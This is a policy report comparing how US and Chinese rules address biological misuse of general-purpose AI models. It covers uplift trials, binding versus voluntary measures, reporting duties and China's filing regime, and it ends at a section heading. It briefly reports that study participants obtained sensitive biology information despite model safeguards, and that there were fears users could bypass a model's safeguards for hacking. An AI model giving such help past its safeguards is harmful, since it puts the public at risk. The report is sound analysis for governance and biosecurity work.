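# How US and Chinese rules treat biological misuse by general-purpose AI models

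## Biological misuse of AI models and who regulates it

Biological misuse of an AI model means using it to help develop, obtain or release a harmful pathogen or toxin. The main concern is general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Kimi, which developers train on broad data and which can do many kinds of task. They aren't designed specifically for biology, but a model that can help a student work out why an experiment failed can in principle help someone who intends harm. Legislators and companies usually write rules that group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, under the initials CBRN.

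Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and authorities in both countries have addressed biological misuse in writing. The measures that apply to developers vary widely in force. A legislature can require a developer to act and fine it for failing to. A company can make the same commitment voluntarily and later drop it. A committee can recommend it to a whole industry without any company agreeing to it. A comparison of the two countries therefore has to establish whether each measure is legally binding, voluntarily adopted or only recommended.

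### What a model can contribute

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest survey of the evidence. The report concludes that general-purpose models can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, including instructions and help with failed procedures. Much of this information is already on the internet, but a novice using a model can get it faster, in context, and with answers to follow-up questions.

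AI models' most striking test scores have been in troubleshooting. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialist questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, reports these figures but cautions that a benchmark score does not establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish.

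Models can also break an objective into steps and work out what each step needs. How much this helps depends on the user. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, but to remain limited by skill and physical execution. An organised group can pool people and equipment to act on the same information. State programmes are already highly capable, so their relative gain is smaller, but they have the means to exploit even a modest improvement.

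Biologists use specialised AI tools trained on proteins or genetic sequences, which are hard to operate without expertise in both biology and computing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry consortium of AI developers, describes how a general-purpose model could lower that barrier by picking the right tool, preparing the inputs and explaining the output. An agent, meaning a model with memory and the ability to use other software, could run several such tools in sequence. The brief also describes the risk that combining general-purpose models with biological tools might let experts do things they could not do before. Most of this is a forecast. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

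### What stays physical

In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, contrasts biological misuse with cyberattacks. A model that finds a flaw in a computer system can also write and run the attack, but someone who wants to do biological harm still has to acquire materials, get access to equipment and do the work by hand. For this reason, SecureBio expects no single clear line at which a model becomes biologically dangerous.

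The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists laboratories, trained personnel, specialised equipment and suppliers of synthetic DNA among the remaining obstacles to biological misuse. It judges that these obstacles still matter but are weakening, partly because some suppliers do not screen their orders. Governments can strengthen them directly. In November 2026 *Science* reported new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Such rules control materials and are separate from any duty on model developers.

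Specialists disagree most about "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. Many sceptics consider it the main reason a chatbot cannot make a novice dangerous. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term combines expert judgement, which takes years to acquire, with routine skills that a beginner can learn much sooner. It concludes that lack of laboratory experience is a weaker barrier than people assume.

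### Uplift and the laboratory trial

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. The baseline is usually a person with ordinary internet access, since an attacker would have that anyway. Early studies tested only written tasks, and Chan and colleagues cite two of them. OpenAI's evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4. RAND, a US research organisation, compared teams' attack plans made with and without a model and found no significant difference in their viability.

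*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only sizeable randomised trial so far of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

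Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. People with models got further through most of the intermediate steps. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

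Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran an analysis after the fact that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest hindrance, no effect, and a success rate more than two and a half times as high. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%. The low completion rate also weakened the main comparison. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, and at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

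Tests at a computer have produced very different results from those in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, some of them practised at writing prompts, and it measured answers to assigned problems. Its multiple and the laboratory one measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly.

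This evidence does not settle what the models of late 2026 can do. The laboratory trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which developers have replaced several times since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some errors that looked like poor laboratory technique came from the models' bad advice. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift, which is plausible, but the inference rests on transcripts rather than on a new trial with new novices.

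The trial's conditions differed from those a real attacker would face. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants may have had more help than an ordinary customer would get. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But participants had only four hours of training in using a model, and none of the automated tools that can now be added to one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited, according to a *New York Times* analysis that the Greek news site enikos.gr relayed in September 2026. He expects that this could change as models built specially for biology improve.

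### Deciding without proof

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the regulator's position an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may prove useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. In biology the wait could be long, because researchers who study real weapons tasks, or publish what they find, risk violating national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They test harmless substitutes instead and disagree about how far the results apply to real weapons tasks. Governments also keep much of the relevant data classified.

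Developers faced the same problem first. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic said they did so because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a weapon, though neither had shown that its model was dangerous. A government that was willing to act on the same uncertainty could regulate now, whereas one that required proof of harm would have to wait for a better trial or an attack.

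So far the companies have made most of these decisions alone. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often not restricted their own commercially valuable models. Their early knowledge of risks is a reason to involve them in writing the rules, but their commercial interests are a reason not to leave the rules to them.

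### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the White House sets federal policy through executive orders and plans. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through powers those agencies already have. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for stronger evaluation of models.

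The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In 2026, amid fears that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and use it for hacking, the department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction. SecureBio argues that the episode shows officials were improvising and would do so again in a biological case.

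The Belfer Center finds no comprehensive federal regime for the most advanced models, and state legislatures have acted in its absence. A state can pass a law that binds developers and carries penalties, or it can do much less, as Virginia did in 2026 when it ordered a study of whether independent bodies could verify AI systems that developers submit voluntarily.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's main regulator of public generative AI services. It enforces the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must file certain services with the authorities before offering them to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications and software, issued the Interim Measures jointly with the CAC and five other bodies. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity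 standards, drafts AI security standards and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses AI risks at length. Whether a TC260 document is binding depends on its type.

### Open-weight models

The two countries' rules also apply to different kinds of products. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's computers, and can filter requests or cut off a user. Developers lose that control once the weights are public, because users can run the model offline, where the developer cannot monitor them, and people with some skill can remove its safeguards.

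Leading Chinese developers favour open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek as companies that primarily pursue this strategy, and gives commercial reasons for it, such as encouraging others to build on a developer's models. The leading US laboratories mostly keep their strongest models closed, although American companies publish open-weight models too. Chinese models are also widely used outside China. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, found that Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single model family. Research papers are a narrow sample, but they show how easily these models spread across borders. A Chinese filing rule can govern whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public in China, but it does not control copies of the company's model on computers in the United States.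 A US law may have just as little effect on the Chinese company that released the model.

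## How to tell mandatory, voluntary and aspirational rules apart

A measure against biological misuse is mandatory when a law or rule in force requires a developer to take it and breach has legal consequences. It is voluntary when a developer chooses to adopt it and can drop it without legal penalty. It is aspirational when someone has stated it as an aim or recommendation but no identified party has committed to carrying it out.

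The words "in force" exclude laws that have not yet taken effect and bills that have not passed. Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance, but only from 2028. Several bills in Congress would impose testing, audits or incident reporting on developers nationwide. None had become law by late November 2026, according to a summary of Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a lawyer's guide.

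The wording of a document is a poor guide to its class. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, which covers the training data and answers of generative AI services, uses "shall" throughout, although Chinese law only encourages companies to follow standards of that type. Four questions are more reliable:

1. Who issued the document, and under what legal power? A committee that writes "must" does not thereby gain the power to compel anyone.
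2. Does it place a duty on developers, or only on officials? Some documents that look like AI regulation are instructions from one part of government to another.
3. What follows from a breach? The answer may be a fine, a ban on selling the product, a lawsuit, or only bad publicity.
4. Does anyone check? A mandatory rule that nobody enforces is still mandatory, but a developer has less reason to fear it.

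### The American instruments

A statute passed by Congress or a state legislature can impose duties on developers directly and set penalties. Federal agencies can issue rules that bind companies as far as the statute allows. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, for example, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government does not publish these letters.

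Executive orders are easier to misread. Richards's guide for Congress, *Executive Orders* (2021), explains that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on Article II of the Constitution or on power delegated by Congress. A later president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation* quotes a 1957 congressional report that found that orders generally govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly. To know whether an order binds a developer, a reader has to find the statute behind it and the agency that will use that statute.

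Section 3 of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, imposes duties only on officials. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop tests of models' cyber capabilities. They must also design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaching the order.

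Companies also sign agreements with the government, which they can leave unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. Tam's guide classifies the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a voluntary safeguard of this kind. CAISI's testing agreements with developers are also voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and that neither companies nor other federal officials have a legal duty to act on its findings.

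Guidance commits companies to even less, because nobody has to sign it. On 16 October 2026, CAISI, by then operating as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary. Strictly, they are aspirational until a developer adopts them, and then they are a voluntary commitment by that developer.

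### The Chinese instruments

China has more layers, and the same committee can draft documents in several of them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government | Binding |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binding, within the limits of higher law |
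| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The State Council's standardisation authority | Not binding by itself |
| Committee technical document | TC260 | Not binding by itself |
| Framework | TC260, with other bodies | Not binding |

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule and bind the providers they cover.

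The difference between mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T) standards comes from the Standardization Law. NPC Observer's legislation tracker page, *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*, lists the 2017 revision as the current text. Under Article 2, in AppInChina's translation of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state "encourages adoption of recommended standards". Article 25 forbids anyone to make, sell, import or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard. A company that does so faces civil liability, penalties under product quality and consumer law, an entry in its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The law attaches no such penalties to recommended standards. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a standards seller's catalogue entry, lists GB/T 45654-2025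 as "National Standard (Recommended)".

A company can nevertheless bind itself to a standard that the law only recommends. Article 27 requires companies to announce which standards they implement, and their products and services must then meet those standards' technical requirements. If they don't, the company is civilly liable under Article 36, so a provider that publicly declares compliance with a GB/T standard is no longer entirely free to ignore it.

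Technical committees such as TC260 draft recommended standards, and ministries may ask them to draft mandatory ones. TC260 also publishes technical documents under its own name, which lack the status of national standards. It based GB/T 45654-2025 on one of these documents, from February 2024. ETO AGORA, a database of AI rules, includes a translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

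TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, and expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. An aspirational passage in a Chinese framework may therefore become a duty later, but only if an authority issues it as one.

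### Naming biological weapons and covering them

Some documents name biological weapons, while others use general terms that may cover them, such as weapons of mass destruction or threats to national security. A developer knows what to test for when a rule names biology. If the wording is general, officials and courts have to decide whether it covers a biological case, and they may never apply it to one. However, general wording can cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee.

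Whether a document is binding has little to do with whether it names biology. Governance Framework 2.0 names biological weapons and recommends keeping sensitive data about them out of training sets, but it is not binding. The US export statute does bind companies. According to Just Security, it lets Commerce require a licence for any activity that Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, a category that includes biological weapons but is not specific to them. Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to participate, and its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, not biological ones.

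Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill, which is still only a proposal before Congress, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release, and the review would examine whether the models could assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

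### A recommended standard that officials use in filing

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, but officials can use it to judge the filings that the Interim Measures require.

That link is the main reason to call the standard mandatory. Its introduction describes it as supporting filing, testing and evaluation, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). The 2024 technical document was more explicit, setting out requirements that providers "must follow" and instructing them to submit a safety assessment when they filed. A company that wants to launch a chatbot has little to gain by testing whether officials would accept other proof of safety.

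However, the Standardization Law sets no penalty for departing from a recommended standard as such. GB/T 45654-2025 is described in its own text as a "reference" for oversight departments, which leaves them free to accept other methods or ask for more. The authorities could also have issued a mandatory standard, which Article 10 of the law provides for where national security or human life is at stake. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China.

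The filing is mandatory, but the standard is best labelled "voluntary, backed by filing", because a provider could in principle satisfy officials under the Interim Measures without following the standard. If it did not satisfy them, its filing would fail, which would be a serious setback. The label fits only services that have to file. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, so a company that only publishes a model's weights appears to fall outside it.

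### A voluntary test with export controls behind it

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can refuse a government test, but the government can restrict the export of a model. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It lifted the restriction on 30 June.

The law firm analysis *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) calls the review "not-so voluntary" because the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out risky. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, also describes the order as voluntary in form. Such controls can also affect domestic users. Anthropic's American users lost access to the models too, because the company could not screen out foreign users at short notice. Given that precedent, a developer may treat a request for early access as mandatory.

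But Anthropic had already given the government a preview and worked with it on the risks, so the restriction was not a punishment for refusing a test, and taking part did not prevent it. The restriction's legal basis is also contested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three earlier advisory opinions had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control, and that an Anthropic customer sued to overturn the directive. If the customer won, the government would lose much of its leverage over developers who refuse a test.

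The evidence supports calling the test "voluntary, backed by export controls". No rule requires a developer to submit a model for testing or sets a penalty for refusing. An export licence requirement is mandatory for the company that receives it, as long as it remains in force. Calling the test itself mandatory would also make it hard to describe what Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would change.

### A safety plan that the company writes itself

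California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a plan for their most advanced models. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Letting a company decide what its duty contains arguably makes the duty less than mandatory. Two developers could set different thresholds for biological risk, choose different tests, and both comply. A cautious company would then face more legal risk than a careless one, because it would have made more commitments it could breach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to devise suitable practices and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power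 to verify their claims.

The law does not prescribe the safeguards, but the duty still meets every part of the definition of a mandatory rule: a legislature imposed it, it falls on developers, and a breach can lead to a penalty. The right label is "mandatory, with content chosen by the company". If a developer outside the law's scope published the same plan, that plan would be voluntary.

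## Reporting and filing with the government

The US and Chinese governments have both required AI developers to report information about their models. The US federal requirement took effect in January 2024 and lasted about a year. It applied to companies building the largest models, and their reports had to cover biological weapons, among other subjects. China has required providers of many public generative AI services to file with the authorities since August 2023.

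### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them (Federal Register, 2023).

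The term "dual-use foundation model" covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data and usable in many contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The definition's first example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

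Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

The third item mentioned biological weapons. The order required the standards institute NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model lowered the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The same passage listed software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication, but no other kind of weapon. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* found that the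 order also named biological weapons in its provisions on capability assessments and on security reviews of federal data, and concluded that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety.

However, the duty covered only the results of "any" red-team testing that the company "has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model for biological misuse had no results to report. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, also reported that companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two developers could therefore have reported very different results for equally dangerous models.

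### The two computing thresholds

The order left Commerce to define which models were large enough to require reporting. In the meantime, the order set two thresholds based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

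Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has published estimates that show how the general threshold worked. It puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 x 10^25 operations and that of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 x 10^26:

- GPT-4: (2 x 10^25) / 10^26 = 0.2, or a fifth of the threshold.
- Grok 4: (5 x 10^26) / 10^26 = 5, or five times the threshold.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the true figure would have to be five times the estimate to reach the order's general threshold. The threshold therefore did not cover the best-known model of its day. Grok 4 was well above it, but xAI released that model in July 2025, after the reporting duty had ended.

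GPT-4's training used about 200 times as many operations as the biological threshold, but that threshold didn't apply because the model was not trained mainly on biological sequences. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024. That is ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one.

The lower threshold may not have fitted the rest of the order. Companies had to report on dual-use foundation models, which by definition needed broad training data and wide applicability. A model trained only on proteins arguably has neither. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* notes that the order did not expressly limit the disclosure duty to dual-use foundation models. A developer of a specialised biological model could therefore have concluded either that it had to report or that it did not.

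The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would reach the general model threshold in a little under 12 days. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power, so the government could learn who was able to train a large model as well as who said they were training one.

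Computing power is a crude measure of biological danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Nobody can test for a dangerous ability until the model exists. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. To account for this, the order directed Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

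### The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) described the survey as the start of the first formal programme for sharing safety information between leading developers and the federal government. Commerce would not say which companies had to answer.

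Section 4.2 gave officials no power to approve or block a model, although industry groups objected that a government review would slow innovation. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release. If a company's answer was worrying, the government would have needed some other power to stop the release.

A single survey would soon be out of date. In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024), which would have worked as follows.

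Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover runs planned up to 15 October. The Bureau would then send questions about security, ownership of the weights, red-team results and other safety matters. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

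The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that would have been about 330 hours each, a small amount of time for businesses of their size.

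The proposal was less specific about biology than the order. Its explanatory part repeated the order's words about biological weapons, but the rule text would have required only results from "relevant AI red-team testing" and other information about safety and national security. Any specific questions about biology would have appeared in the questionnaire. The Bureau left models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey.

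Commerce took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024 but never issued a final version. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy.

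The public cannot see what the companies reported about biology that year. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This confidentiality probably made companies more candid, but outsiders cannot judge whether the reports influenced any decision.

### Whether the Defense Production Act could be used again

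Trump's revocation of the order did not change the statute behind it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where it is needed to administer the Act, expressly including for studies of US industry's capacity to support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to supply the information can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A fine of that size would be unlikely to deter a leading AI company, though the risk of prosecution might.

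This power predates Biden's AI order. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau traced it to Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to several departments. As long as that delegation stands, Commerce could in principle send developers another survey without a new law or AI order. It would not need a new procedure either, since it had planned to collect the reports under an existing clearance for industry surveys. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) placed the Act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced models, but thought a full oversight system would almost certainly need legislation.

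The Trump administration is generally willing to use the Act. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported in October 2026 that the administration was invoking the law to increase fuel production. In November the Bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, and Newsroom America classed the survey under the same Act. But Congress renews most of the Act's powers for limited periods, so a future survey of AI developers would be possible only if section 705 were still in force.

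The stronger legal doubt is whether the Defense Production Act covers the misuse of a chatbot. A Mercatus Center paper on Biden's order describes the Act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act defines national defence fairly broadly, including homeland security, but the definition still refers to programmes such as military production and the protection of critical infrastructure.

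In 2024, Commerce argued that defence manufacturers were starting to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries or non-state actors who might use such models to develop weapons, so the government needed to know what dangerous abilities developers had found.

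The early steps are ordinary industrial policy, and a court would probably accept them. Only the last step justifies asking about biological weapons, and its link to industry is weaker because a biological attack mainly endangers the public, not the supply of military equipment. A one-time study of the AI industry that included questions on biology would be fairly easy to defend, but a permanent quarterly reporting requirement, imposed mainly to monitor misuse by customers, would be more open to challenge. No court ruled on this question before the revocation.

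The administration's preference for voluntary testing makes a revival unlikely for now. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory licensing, but another law could still be used to require reporting, because a company that must report a model does not need permission to release it. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under existing export-control law, a step that Mayer Brown calls unprecedented, so Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) goes too far in stating that any regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress.

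### Federal reporting in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal law or rule in force requires a developer to tell the government what its model can do in biology or to report a biological incident involving the model. Some developers share information with CAISI under voluntary agreements, and some states require incident reports.

The closest federal arrangement is the voluntary, cyber-focused framework under Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part or officials define the covered models narrowly. Brianna Rosen of the AI policy think tank IAPS urged officials to consider CBRN capabilities too, so that the government would keep track of those risks. It is unclear whether they did. In mid-October, Conner noted in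 *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had not published its framework and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Several bills would create a federal duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a biological reporting rule. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) apparently describes the same bill, introduced on 25 June. Commerce would designate models that posed significant risks to national security or public safety, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats among the reportable matters, along with theft of a model's weights.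 Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

Moran's bill would require a company to report when it discovered a danger, whereas Biden's order required reports from any company training a large model, whether or not it had found anything wrong. The bill would get urgent news to officials faster but give them less information at other times, and a developer that avoided testing for biological misuse would find fewer dangers to report.

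The FRONTIER Act has broader aims and more prominent sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026 with support from Democrats, including Lori Trahan, who had worked with Obernolte on an earlier draft. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) cites the sponsors' summary, which refers to catastrophic risk in general. That could well include a biological incident, depending on the definitions in the final text.

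The bill has moved slowly, partly because of a dispute over state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict.

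Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office, which would have overseen advanced models, lapsed this way when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The prospects may be better in the next Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November and, as Lau and colleagues report, have promised to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Moran also co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. The president could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

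### Which services must file in China

China's filing duty applies to public services rather than to models themselves. The Interim Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally, or offer it only abroad, without filing under these rules.

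Article 17 narrows the group further, to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Chinese regulators had already used this phrase in a 2018 rule on security assessments for internet services. That rule lists examples such as forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos and live streaming, and adds any service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that could mobilise people to take a particular action. Officials have applied the phrase broadly to generative AI, so a company launching a general chatbot will probably have to file.

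A provider covered by Article 17 must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice these have become two separate procedures, and most large chatbot providers go through both.

### The algorithm registry

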